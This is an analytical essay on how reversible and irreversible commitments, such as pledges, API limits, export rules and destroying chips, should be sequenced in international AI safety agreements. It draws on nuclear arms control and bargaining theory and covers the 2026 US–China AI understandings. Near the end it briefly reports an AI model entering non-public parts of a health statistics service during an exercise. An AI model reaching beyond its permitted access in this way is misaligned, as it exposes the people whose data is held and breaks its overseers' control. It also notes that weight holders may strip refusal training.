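# Reversible and Irreversible Commitments in International AI Safety Agreements: What to Give Up, and in What Order

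## What makes a commitment reversible or irreversible

In an international AI safety agreement, states accept limits on the AI systems they build or use, on condition that others accept similar limits. These limits differ greatly in how easily a state can reverse them. Suppose one state promises not to train any model above a certain size, and a second state destroys the chips it would have used to train such a model. At first, neither state trains the model. If relations worsen a year later, the first state can begin training as soon as its government gives the order, but the second must first replace its chips. That may take years, and other countries may refuse to sell them.

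The promise is a reversible commitment because the party making it can undo it quickly and cheaply. Crushing the chips is irreversible in the practical sense that undoing it is slow or expensive.

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model does well at predicting text or completing tasks. Training a leading model is expensive, but the result is a file that fits on a portable drive, and anyone with a copy can run the model. AI chips are processors that perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's H100 is a common unit of comparison, so a country's computing power can be expressed in H100-equivalents. Training a leading model takes many thousands of AI chips working together for weeks or months. Developers keep the chips in data centres, which are large buildings with heavy power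 supplies and cooling, and the largest are visible from space.

A state that gives something up will want to know whether the other side has done the same. Verification lets it check, using inspectors, satellite photographs, seals, sensors and records. It will also want to know how much warning it would get if the other side changed its mind. This is measured by breakout time, the time a party would need, after leaving the agreement or cheating on it, to reach the capability the agreement forbids. Both worries come from what political scientists call the commitment problem. A deal can fail, even when both sides would gain from keeping it, because one expects the other to profit by breaking it later. A step that is slow to undo eases that fear better than a promise does, but it also exposes whoever takes it first, so the order of steps matters.

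### The scale of irreversibility

Most of the careful thinking on this subject comes from nuclear disarmament. *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011), a study for the London non-profit VERTIC, proposes defining irreversibility as "the costs and difficulty of reversal", a scale on which it marks five levels. The study argues that the dictionary meaning, an act that nobody can undo, does not suit weapons because a state with the will and the resources can always rearm.

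At level one, the lowest, a state dismantles its warheads and stops making fissile material for weapons (the enriched uranium or plutonium that explodes). At level two it also destroys the pits, the shaped metal cores of the warheads. At level three it destroys all its stocks of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, and accepts monitoring of every nuclear facility. At level four it eliminates the plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel, and at level five it gives up all nuclear facilities, including power reactors. A state at level one has already disarmed by the VERTIC definition, since it has no weapons left, but it could rebuild its arsenal fairly soon.

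Even level five is not irreversible in the dictionary sense, because knowledge survives. A government can burn its documents, but no inspector can prove that it kept no copies, and its engineers still remember much of the know-how. Some of that know-how does fade, and Cliff and colleagues cite the machinists who shape warhead components, who learn their skill from one another on the job. If a generation of them died without training successors, later ones would have to reinvent the craft. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, goes further and describes a weapons programme as a social system that falls apart unless people keep funding it, staffing it and believing in it. Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025), in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), are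 less hopeful because the basic science is decades old and a determined state could recreate the rest, perhaps with a cruder design. AI may be a harder case, because a good deal of its know-how is in published papers and code, which remain after the people who wrote them retire.

The value of a step also depends on what the state keeps. Demolishing a pit factory is a serious setback for a state with no pits, as Cliff and colleagues point out, but hardly matters to one with plenty in storage. The US National Academy of Sciences took a similar view of surplus weapons plutonium in 1994. It advised making the material about as hard to reuse as the plutonium in spent fuel from civilian power stations, reasoning that going further would add little security while the much larger civilian stock existed. Similarly, a state that deletes a model's weights but keeps the chips, data and engineers has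 given up only the time and money needed to retrain it.

A state can reverse some steps at the same time, so its breakout time can be shorter than the sum of their separate reversal times. For example, a hypothetical state might need 24 months to rebuild a data centre, 18 months to obtain chips and 4 months to train a model. It can rebuild the data centre while it obtains the chips, but it needs both before it can train, so its breakout time is 28 months rather than 46. The breakout time would still be 28 months if the state had kept its chips and dismantled only the data centre.

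### From the 1990s talks to the NPT

The principle entered diplomacy through US–Russian arms control. In January 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin committed to the "transparency and irreversibility" of nuclear reductions, according to Wilton Park's *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, a briefing paper for a 2022 conference of officials and experts. Their joint working group defined irreversibility narrowly, to mean that fissile material either side declared surplus should not go into new weapons. Russia ended the group's work in the autumn of 1995, though parts of it continued under other agreements.

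The idea then moved to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states renounce nuclear weapons and all parties agree to pursue disarmament negotiations. The treaty's review conference in 2000 agreed on 13 "practical steps", the fifth of which applied the principle of irreversibility to nuclear disarmament and related arms control and reduction measures. The 2010 conference repeated the commitment, but neither conference defined irreversibility. The parties may prefer to leave it undefined. Under the older rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, inspections can end once material is "practically irrecoverable". Mayhew and Sokov, in *Understanding the Principle of Irreversibility*, think the agency's members probably left that phrase undefined on purpose. Later attempts to set technical criteria for it failed.

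### Nine steps, rated

Mayhew and colleagues rated the effect of nine disarmament steps on irreversibility as limited, moderate or significant. They generally use "rearmament" to mean producing ten or more weapons. They did not score verification, but they discuss how hard it is to check most of the steps, and the last column below summarizes their remarks.

| Step | Consequence for irreversibility | Effect on the time to rearm | Checking |
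|---|---|---|---|
| Taking warheads off missiles and aircraft | Limited | Fairly easy to reverse | Satellites could notice a large reversal |
| Monitoring stored warheads and pits | Limited | Technically easy to reverse | Storage sites are very secret |
| Destroying pits | Moderate | Months to a year if a pit factory still works, otherwise years | Inspectors must not see weapon designs |
| Ending pit production | Moderate | Months or years for some 10–100 pits | Secret production is hard to detect |
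| Destroying or disabling pit factories | Significant | Several years | Site visits work; small hidden workshops could escape them |
| Making fissile material unusable | Significant | At least two to five years | Monitors followed most of the process in a US–Russian uranium deal |
| Destroying or disabling military fissile-material plants and reactors | Significant | About five years, less with civilian plants in place | Converted plants need continuing inspection |
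| Ending investment in weapons design laboratories | Significant | No estimate | Difficult and never fully reliable |
| Destroying all enrichment and reprocessing plants, civilian ones included | Significant | Five to ten years, perhaps longer | Easy at known sites |

The times are expert judgements, not measurements, and the ratings are coarse, with five of the nine steps in the top category. The general pattern still seems sound. Removing a weapon from use delays its return only briefly, while removing the means of making its scarcest ingredient delays it by years. The study also finds that the steps that give the most confidence tend to be less feasible. It predicts that states would refuse the most reliable step, the last in the table, because it would threaten their nuclear power industries.

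To learn what governments would accept, the study used 16 off-the-record interviews with officials and an anonymous survey, with input from three of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT and from 14 other states. For most steps, both groups largely wanted a legally binding treaty with verification. No participating state without nuclear weapons would accept less for weapons-related enrichment and reprocessing plants. One nuclear-weapon state thought a political commitment was enough for ending weapons work at laboratories, which is among the hardest steps to verify. Two of the three nuclear-weapon states strongly disagreed that a political declaration could give sufficient assurance that a state was not rebuilding dismantled military plants. The third agreed, while most of the other states disagreed. Three respondents are too few to show what nuclear-armed governments think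 in general.

### Time, cost, notice and proof

People often use "irreversible" to cover four separate properties. Two of these, reversal time and reversal cost, overlap because spending more can make reversal faster. Mayhew and colleagues note, for example, that the Manhattan Project produced the first nuclear weapons in about four years, starting with almost no nuclear infrastructure. A rich state in a crisis may therefore reverse in a year a commitment that a poor state could not reverse in ten. Reversal cost also includes sanctions and the risk that rivals will rearm in response.

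Another factor is the chance that others would notice the reversal. Putting warheads back on missiles is technically easy, but doing it on a militarily useful scale takes time and satellites might see it, so rivals could respond in kind. Secret research at a design laboratory might go unnoticed for years. The other side needs enough time between the warning and the danger, so a step that can be reversed quickly but in full view can be safer for them than one that can be reversed slowly but in secret.

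The remaining property is whether anyone can verify the original step. Cliff and colleagues insist on separating verifiability from irreversibility, although diplomats habitually pair the two. Verification can detect a reversal, and the prospect of detection may deter one, but verification cannot prevent a state from going ahead. For example, placing warheads in a monitored store is easy to undo even if the checking is excellent. Deleting model weights could be harder to undo, because retraining might be slow and expensive, but the other side may have no way to confirm that every copy is gone.

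### Physical, legal and political barriers

Crushed chips and demolished plants are physical barriers to reversal that limit a state's capacity, regardless of what its government wants. In a scenario from Cliff and colleagues, new leaders take power after disarmament and want the weapons back. If the public supports them or acquiesces, the main obstacles left are technical and financial.

A legal barrier is an obligation that stays in force even when a party wants to end it. Most arms treaties are weak legal barriers because they contain a clause that lets a party withdraw. Drafters can limit the effect of withdrawal. For example, an international commission proposed in 2009 that, under a future ban on producing fissile material for weapons, inspection agreements should remain in force after a state withdraws. Legal barriers also depend on enforcement. The IAEA can only detect and report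 a breach, and the UN Security Council, where five states hold a veto, must decide how to respond.

Political barriers act on a state's intent to reverse a commitment, which Ritchie distinguishes from its capacity to do so. They include reputation, domestic opinion and habits that strengthen over time. One person interviewed by the Vienna researchers dismissed political declarations as "instantaneously reversible", which is formally true, but a declaration can add to the effect of a physical step. When France dismantled its Pacific nuclear test site and its plants for producing weapons material, it declared the steps irreversible and invited outsiders to visit. Mayhew and colleagues report that other states broadly accepted this without intrusive verification. Because France had also dismantled the facilities, the case cannot show what a declaration achieves alone.

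Analysts disagree about whether more irreversibility is always better. The writer Jonathan Schell argued that the ability to rebuild would keep the peace in a disarmed world, because any state tempted to rearm would know that others could quickly follow. The National Academy of Sciences objected that permitted weapons work would give cover to cheats, and that states poised to rearm might race to do so in a crisis. The arms control scholars Joseph Rodgers and Heather Williams describe a related "irreversibility paradox": the measures that make an agreement hard to undo also make states reluctant to join it, so they ask for ways out. Schell's argument holds only if every party can rebuild at about the same speed. If one party could return to the forbidden capability in a month and its rival needed two years, reversibility would favour the faster party and deter only the slower one.

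AI commitments also range from easy to hard to undo, and the table lists them roughly in that order. An API restriction limits who may use a model through its developer's servers, or what they may use it for. In escrow, a third party takes control of an asset, which the owner forfeits if they break the agreement.

| AI commitment | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|
| Pledge not to train above a set size | A government decision |
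| API restriction | A change of settings |
| Export rule on AI chips | A new regulation or licence |
| Chips held abroad in escrow | Their return, or replacements |
| Deleting model weights | A hidden copy, or retraining |
| Destroying AI chips | Buying or making new ones |
| Dismantling data centres | Rebuilding halls, power and cooling |
| Dismantling chip factories | Rebuilding an industry |

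## Why the order and size of steps matter: the theory

States that agree to disarm must decide how much each gives up at a time and who moves first. They could make all their concessions in one day or spread them over years in small steps. Economists and political scientists have studied this choice since the 1950s, mostly for weapons, territory and shared projects, and much of what they found applies to AI chips.

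### Dividing a large exchange into small ones

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling describes two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. If one pays first, the other can keep its money. Both foresee this, so neither pays. Schelling proposes splitting the million into many small contributions. Each party then risks only one contribution at a time and keeps the other on a "short tether", because a party that cheats saves one contribution but loses the rest of the deal.

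He also recommends practice bargains on minor issues, which let each side show that it understands the long-term value of good faith. A record of successful small deals also lets a party propose a large one without looking desperate for it.

The remedy works only if each side can see whether the other has done its part. When neither side can observe the thing that matters, Schelling advises tying the bargain to something they can observe. For example, a briber who cannot see how a voter votes can agree to pay only if the election is won. Similarly, an AI agreement might limit chips because inspectors can count them more easily than they can tell what runs on them.

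### A worked exchange

Suppose two states each hold 100 units of AI chips. A state gains 3 for each unit its rival destroys, because it becomes safer, and loses 2 for each unit of its own that it destroys. If both destroy everything, each gains 300 and loses 200, so each is 100 better off. But a state that keeps its chips while its rival complies gains 300, which is 200 more than if it had destroyed them too. If there is only one exchange, neither state has future dealings to lose by cheating, so both cheat and the deal fails.

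Ten equal steps of 10 units do not prevent cheating. A state that cheats at the first step saves 20 and forfeits nine later steps worth 10 each, but this deters cheating only if the states expect the later steps to happen. Both states will cheat at the tenth step because nothing follows it. Knowing this, they have no later cooperation to lose at the ninth step and will cheat there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so neither state destroys anything.

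The success of an endless series of steps depends on how much the states care about later gains, which economists express as a discount factor, δ. A discount factor of 0.95 means that a benefit one round away is worth 95% of the same benefit now. Let each step be r times the size of the one before. Cheating at a step of size s saves 2s. Keeping the agreement brings a net gain of 1 for every unit in the later steps, which after discounting adds up to s × δr/(1 − δr). This gain is at least as large as the 2s saved by cheating whenever δr is at least 2/3.

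With a discount factor of 0.95, r must therefore be at least about 0.70. A series that starts at s and shrinks in this way adds up to s/(1 − r), so if the total is 100 units, the first step can be at most about 30. The table compares this fastest series with a slower one.

| Step | Fastest series (r ≈ 0.70): units destroyed | Total | Slower series (r = 0.8): units destroyed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
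| 1 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 21 | 51 | 16 | 36 |
| 3 | 15 | 65 | 13 | 49 |
| 4 | 10 | 76 | 10 | 59 |
| 5 | 7 | 83 | 8 | 67 |

The fastest series has no margin for error, because at every step cheating saves exactly as much as it forfeits. In the slower one, cheating at the first step saves 40 and forfeits about 63. Greater patience allows a larger first step, but only up to a third of the total, because r cannot fall below 2/3 even if the discount factor is almost 1.

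Slow detection does more damage, because a state that can cheat for one extra round before its rival notices saves its share of two steps instead of one. The condition then becomes (δr)² ≥ 2/3, which raises the minimum r to about 0.86 and cuts the largest first step from 30 units to 14.

Every real series ends, since someone must eventually destroy the last chip. A series with a fixed end can still work if there is a small outside penalty for cheating, such as sanctions or a damaged reputation. In this example, the single exchange needs a penalty of 200, while ten equal steps need a penalty of 20, enough to deter cheating on the last step. Ten shrinking steps, from about 31 units down to about 1, need a penalty of only 2.3. A schedule that leaves little for the end is therefore much easier to enforce than one with equal steps.

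### Cooperation that can only increase

The endless series is a special case of a more general model in Lockwood and Thomas (2002), *Gradualism and Irreversibility*. In each round of a game that never ends, two players simultaneously choose a level of cooperation, knowing all of each other's past choices. Neither can ever go below its previous level. A player's payoff is continuous, falling as its own level rises and growing as the other's rises. Both players have the same payoff function and the same discount factor, below 1. If they always choose the same level as each other, they do better as it rises, up to some best level. Lockwood and Thomas name disarmament as an application, since complex weapons may be hard to rebuild.

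In this model, a player's harshest punishment for cheating is to refuse to increase cooperation any further. If the players jumped straight to the best level, they would have no further increase to withhold, so neither could trust the other to make the jump. Lockwood and Thomas prove that on the best path the players can sustain, either nobody cooperates at all or the level of cooperation rises in every round without ever reaching its limit.

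That limit depends on the payoffs. In the worked exchange, the loss and gain from destroying a unit are the same for every unit, and the total destroyed approaches 100 if the discount factor is above 2/3. At 2/3 or below, the states destroy nothing. If the payoffs change smoothly instead, the limit depends on the ratio of a player's loss from raising its own level of cooperation slightly to its gain from the same rise by the other player. Cooperation approaches the level at which this ratio equals the discount factor. At the best level the ratio is 1, so the limit is strictly below the best level for any discount factor below 1.

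For example, suppose a player's benefit equals the other's level of cooperation and its cost is half the square of its own level. The best level is 1, but cooperation only approaches a limit equal to the discount factor, δ. With a δ of 0.8, cooperation starts at 0.4 and rises gradually towards 0.8. Near the best level, another joint increase brings almost no net gain because the cost nearly cancels the benefit. A player that skips its own share still saves nearly the whole cost, and the remaining future gains are too small to outweigh that saving. Greater patience narrows the gap between the limit and the best level, but the gap vanishes only as δ approaches 1.

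Each further chip a state destroys seems likely to hurt it more than the last. A state would presumably start with its oldest chips, and the last ones, which might run its intelligence services, would be the most painful to lose. If so, an agreement that relies only on irreversible steps will probably leave each side with some of its chips.

### What irreversibility takes away

A state that destroys its chips shows good faith by giving up something valuable, and the other side no longer has to fear that it will suddenly switch them back on. But the state also loses a way to punish cheating, because it can no longer reverse the step.

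Suppose instead that the two states switch their chips off rather than destroying them, and either can switch them on again within one round. In each round, a state gains 3 for every unit its rival has idle and loses 2 for every idle unit of its own. If both switch off all 100 units, a state that keeps the agreement gains 100 per round, worth 2,000 in total with a discount factor of 0.95. A state that cheats gets 300 once, after which its rival switches its own chips back on and the gains stop. Because keeping the agreement is worth more than cheating, both can switch off all 100 units on the first day, whereas states that destroy chips can begin with only 30.

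Partial reversibility also helps players cooperate. Lockwood and Thomas report an extension in which players can lower their cooperation by a small fixed percentage in each round. This makes both cheating more profitable and punishment harsher, but the harsher punishment matters more when the amount of reversibility is small. If the players are patient enough, any amount of reversibility lets them reach the best level of cooperation at once.

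Reversible steps also allow small punishments for small breaches. Schelling observes that a donor's threat to end all aid is hard to believe, because carrying it out would hurt both sides, but a threat to cut aid slightly for each small misuse of funds is believable. Likewise, a state that has agreed to leave chips idle could switch on a few of them in response to a minor violation.

All this assumes that the victim of cheating can still respond effectively after the first round. If one round is enough to train an AI system that gives its owner a lasting advantage, the victim will turn its own chips back on too late. Schelling mentions two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes and may have to destroy its usefulness to be sure. The case for destroying chips is likewise strongest where a sudden reversal could be decisive. Where cheating does limited damage and the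 victim can respond quickly, sealing chips rather than destroying them may support a larger deal.

### Steps that shift the balance of power

Chips may also help a state in its next round of bargaining, so a state that gives them up may face larger demands later. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) studies this problem with territory. In each round, one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Each state's odds of winning that war depend on how much territory it held in the previous round.

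Fearon shows that the second state will give up territory rather than fight, even though each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. This holds if neither state likes risk for its own sake, the territory can be divided into pieces of any size, and the odds of winning change smoothly with territory. The first state then takes pieces too small to be worth a war. Suppose each state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the discount factor is 0.95, and war would do the second state harm equal to a fifth of the value of owning all the territory forever. The second state then gives up 1% of the territory per round. If territory had no effect on power, it would give up 20% at once.

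Fearon finds that the slicing usually stops at a rough balance between the two states if extra territory changes the odds of winning a war only a little, but that the weaker state tends to lose nearly everything if it changes them a lot.

Peace can break down when the next concession has to be large, either because the thing at stake cannot be divided or because giving it up would shift power sharply, as surrendering a mountain pass might. The closest AI equivalent may be a country's only advanced chip factory. Half a factory may be of little use, so the country might refuse to close it even after accepting many smaller steps.

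*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) calculates how large a jump in power must be to cause war. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size can lead to war if the states are patient enough, but only because what war destroys becomes negligible compared with an endless future. Powell assumes instead that war destroys a fixed fraction of everything at stake. Bargaining then fails when the shift in power within one round exceeds what the states would save by not fighting. For very patient states, if war destroys 20% of what is at stake, one side's chance of winning must jump by more than 25 percentage points in one round for bargaining to fail.

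Splitting such a shift into instalments does not solve the problem by itself. A state that cares greatly about the future, and knows it will lose 60 points over three rounds and cannot stop the loss, will compare war today with its position after the third round. Instalments help if the state can refuse the next one when the other side breaks its word.

Matched steps can avoid the shift, but giving up equal amounts can still cause it. Suppose one state has 100 units of chips and its rival has 60. If each destroys 50, the ratio between them goes from 5:3 to 5:1, and the weaker state has good reason to refuse. If each destroys half, they keep 50 and 30, and the ratio stays the same.

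### Costly signals

In the models so far, each state knows what the other wants. In practice, a state may suspect that its rival is disarming only to gain time. Political scientists call an action a costly signal if the sacrifice it involves helps make a promise believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this idea to a United States that might acquire decisive power through AI. Its adversaries might attack beforehand unless they believed it would not use that power to destroy or subjugate them. The paper sorts costly signals into four kinds.

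| Signal | When the state bears the cost | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to respect other states' sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | Immediately, whatever it does later | Money already spent on making AI models follow that pledge |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same research |
| Reducible cost | Immediately, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Assets placed in escrow |

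Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs cannot separate an honest state from an aggressive one when the prize is decisive power. Suppose each side would lose 10 in a war, and decisive power is worth 50 to an aggressive state and nothing extra to an honest one. The rival will attack unless it sees the state take on a sunk cost as a signal of honesty. An honest state will accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive state will accept up to 60, because it avoids the war and also gains decisive power. Any sunk cost large enough to deter the aggressive state from signaling will therefore deter the honest one too. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

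Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they leave a state worse off if it breaks its promise. In the same example, that loss must be at least 50 to make even an aggressive state keep its promise. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation would be so large. Voters might forgive a broken promise to an adversary, and a state with decisive power might no longer need other countries' goodwill. An honest government might also turn aggressive later. If the rival would lose 100 from being dominated and 10 from war, war is its better choice when the chance of this change is above 10%.

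The proof concerns sunk costs that leave the prize unchanged. Destroying chips is a sunk cost in that the owner loses their value whatever it does next, but it also makes decisive power harder to obtain. Suppose the rival thinks there is an even chance that the other state is aggressive, and would lose 100 if an aggressive state gained decisive power. The other state has a 60% chance of gaining that power with all its chips, and a 10% chance with most of them destroyed. Destroying them therefore reduces the rival's expected loss from waiting from 30 to 5. The rival would lose 10 in a war, so it no longer has reason to attack.

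When a state destroys its chips, its rival may learn nothing about its intentions, because even an aggressive state would destroy them if it were certain of being attacked for keeping them. If an attack is only possible, destroying the chips can be evidence of honesty, because an aggressive state would be giving up a chance at a prize that an honest state does not value.

Under Patell and Guest's argument, therefore, a state may still reassure others by destroying chips, depending on whether and for how long this limits what it can do. Destroying chips that the state can replace in six months reduces the danger for about six months. If the state has a hidden stock large enough for its plans, or no longer needs so many chips, the destruction is only a sunk cost. Patell and Guest also discuss foreclosure guarantees, which make the feared act very difficult or impossible. Destroying enough chips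 would come close to being one.

### The value of waiting

Even a state that trusts its rival may have reason to delay an irreversible step. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when the value of leaving it undeveloped is uncertain. If people will know more later, preserving the land has an extra benefit, because they can use that knowledge to decide whether to develop it. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

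Suppose that a state gains 60 from destroying a stock of chips if advanced AI proves too dangerous to use, and loses 40 if AI proves safe. At even odds, destroying them now gains it 10 on average. If the state will learn within a year whether AI is safe, it can wait and destroy the chips only if AI proves dangerous, which gains it 30 on average. Waiting is better unless the state loses more than 20 from the delay itself.

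For AI, the delay may well do more harm than that, since the state or its rival might build the dangerous system during the year, and that could be irreversible too. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's argument favours delay most clearly when the information arrives whether or not anyone acts. Evidence about the dangers of AI may arrive this way. But a state cannot learn whether its rival will match the destruction of chips, or whether inspectors can confirm it, until someone destroys some. This favours destroying a small number of chips early as a trial, while both sides keep most of the others switched off.

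## Steps that are cheap to undo: the US–China understandings of 2026, access limits and export rules

The AI commitments that the United States and China made in 2026 are far smaller than a trial destruction of chips. The two governments promised to talk, to warn each other of AI incidents and, according to the American account, to keep people involved in military decisions. Either government could abandon these commitments in a day. Limits on who may use a model are almost as easy to lift. Export rules take longer to change, and their effects can continue after the rules are lifted.

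### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington.

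That visit produced two AI agreements, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists together as the seventh item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The countries would set up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. They would also set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi also said the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse of AI, though his ministry's list does not include this.

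In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House called the same two agreements a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". It said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" for AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the Chinese ministry kept to "AI". The difference could cause trouble because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. If an ordinary AI program damaged a power grid, a Chinese official might expect a warning while an American official thought the incident didn't involve SI.

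Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents it covers or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese summary mentioned neither topic.

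It is unclear whether the November round took place. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that the governments had not announced a date. A week later, Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion piece on what the dialogue should cover next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as planned for November. Neither government appears to have published any results.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi both thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails for SI, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of SI and would not allow it.

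Bessent described a further understanding the next day, in an interview covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover a drone choosing a target, but also of a rule for "major" operations, which might not cover that. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

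The Chinese account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), is vaguer. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account contains nothing about guardrails or military decisions.

This does not prove that China disagrees. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Arms Control Today, 2026) reports that in May the White House announced the leaders had agreed Iran could not have a nuclear weapon, and that Chinese statements did not confirm it. By September the Chinese ministry's own list included a similar understanding on Iran. But a government can deny having made a commitment until it has stated it in its own words.

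### Who can undo each step, and who would notice

The table compares these understandings with other steps that are cheap to undo. The times are rough judgements.

| Step | Who can undo it | How fast | Main cost of undoing it | Would others notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' pledge | Either leader | At once | Reputation; the rival may follow | Only if the breach is public |
| Incident channel | Either government | At once | Loses the other side's warnings | Yes if it closes, perhaps not if one side withholds reports |
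| Company safety policy | The company, unless a law requires it | Days or weeks | Criticism from staff, customers and officials | Yes if it publishes the change |
| API restriction | The developer | Minutes | Usually small | Blocked users would; use inside the company stays hidden |
| Export control | The government that issued it | Days to months | The rival gains chips; opposition at home | Yes for a rule, not always for a licence |
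| Agreed limit on capability | Any developer taking part | One decision, then the time needed for training | Competitors may drop the limit too | Only with access to the developer's tests |

A government can easily close a channel of communication. China suspended several forms of contact with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022 (Axios, *Biden and China's Xi agree to resume military-to-military communications*, 2023). The two presidents restored the military talks only in November 2023. By then, according to the United States Institute of Peace, concern was growing about close calls between the two forces at sea, with too few channels to resolve them. The talks were easy to restore, but they would have been unavailable if a crisis had occurred during those 15 months.

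Company safety policies are usually conditional promises, which Holden Karnofsky called if-then commitments in a 2024 piece for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay developing or releasing the model until they are. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon unless its protections reliably stop determined users from getting that help. When Karnofsky wrote, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already published detailed policies of this kind.

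Such a promise is easy to make because it requires little until a model reaches the threshold. People can accept it whether they expect that to happen next year or never. The difficulty comes later, when the company has a valuable model and must judge whether its promise requires a delay. If a law made the policy binding, the company would no longer get to decide whether to abandon it.

API restrictions depend on the developer keeping control of the model. The developer can block a country, a customer or a type of request, and lift the block in minutes. Outsiders could test whether blocked requests had started to work, but could not see whether the developer's own staff or its government was using an unrestricted version. Karnofsky warns that anyone with the weights may be able to undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. If someone steals the weights or the developer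 publishes them, the restriction's failure may be permanent, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

Developers could also agree to limit how capable their models become, which would require a way to measure capability. One possible measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so the agreement would set a minimum perplexity.

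A developer that left such an agreement would still need time to train a model that broke the limit. That could give others some warning, but they would need to see the training or test the model themselves, because a developer measures perplexity on its own computers. Perplexity would also not reflect some gains in ability. A developer could stay within the limit and still improve its model through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, because this can make a model better at a task without making it better at predicting text.

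### Why the effects of an export rule can outlast it

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne. The rule is a reversible commitment because the department can loosen it by issuing another rule or granting licences. The effects of loosening or tightening it are harder to undo.

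If the United States loosened the rule and sold China 100,000 chips, tightening it again would not bring them back. With rented chips, the data centre's operator can cut off a customer as soon as the rule changes, but the customer keeps any model it has already trained and downloaded.

Tightening export controls can have lasting effects because it gives the buyer a reason to make its own chips. Suppose a country that can no longer import chips starts building a $20 billion factory, and the controls end after it has spent $15 billion. Finishing the factory would cost another $5 billion and save the country $8 billion on imports. The country will finish it, although saving $8 billion would never have justified spending $20 billion. The possibility that the supplier will bring the controls back gives the country another reason to finish.

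Recent chip sales fit this account. Bessent said China could still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence, but had placed few orders because it was trying to build its own chip industry. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese commentators expected further curbs to push the country's firms towards self-sufficiency. The low orders might also reflect the terms of the licences or pressure from Beijing. Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are probably many years behind. If so, the controls may have gained the United States time, even if they also created a competitor.

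This makes relief from export controls an awkward concession to offer in an AI agreement. China would know that a later US government could withdraw the relief, so it would give less weight to a promise of future sales. Delivering the chips first would be more convincing, but the United States could not take them back if China then broke the deal.

### Cheap talk or a first step

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and is not bound by it. Suppose one government thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is sincere about keeping AI under human control. A sincere government would certainly sign a pledge to do so, and an insincere one would sign 95% of the time. After seeing the signature, the first government should raise its estimate to only about 51%.

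A message that commits the sender to nothing can still be useful when the sender has no reason to lie, as with some AI accidents. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026, though the company found no evidence that individual records had been accessed. If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have taken the intrusion for an American attack, and both governments would have wanted a quick explanation. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that such a misreading remains possible because the two countries have no shared criteria for notifying each other or common understanding of how to respond.

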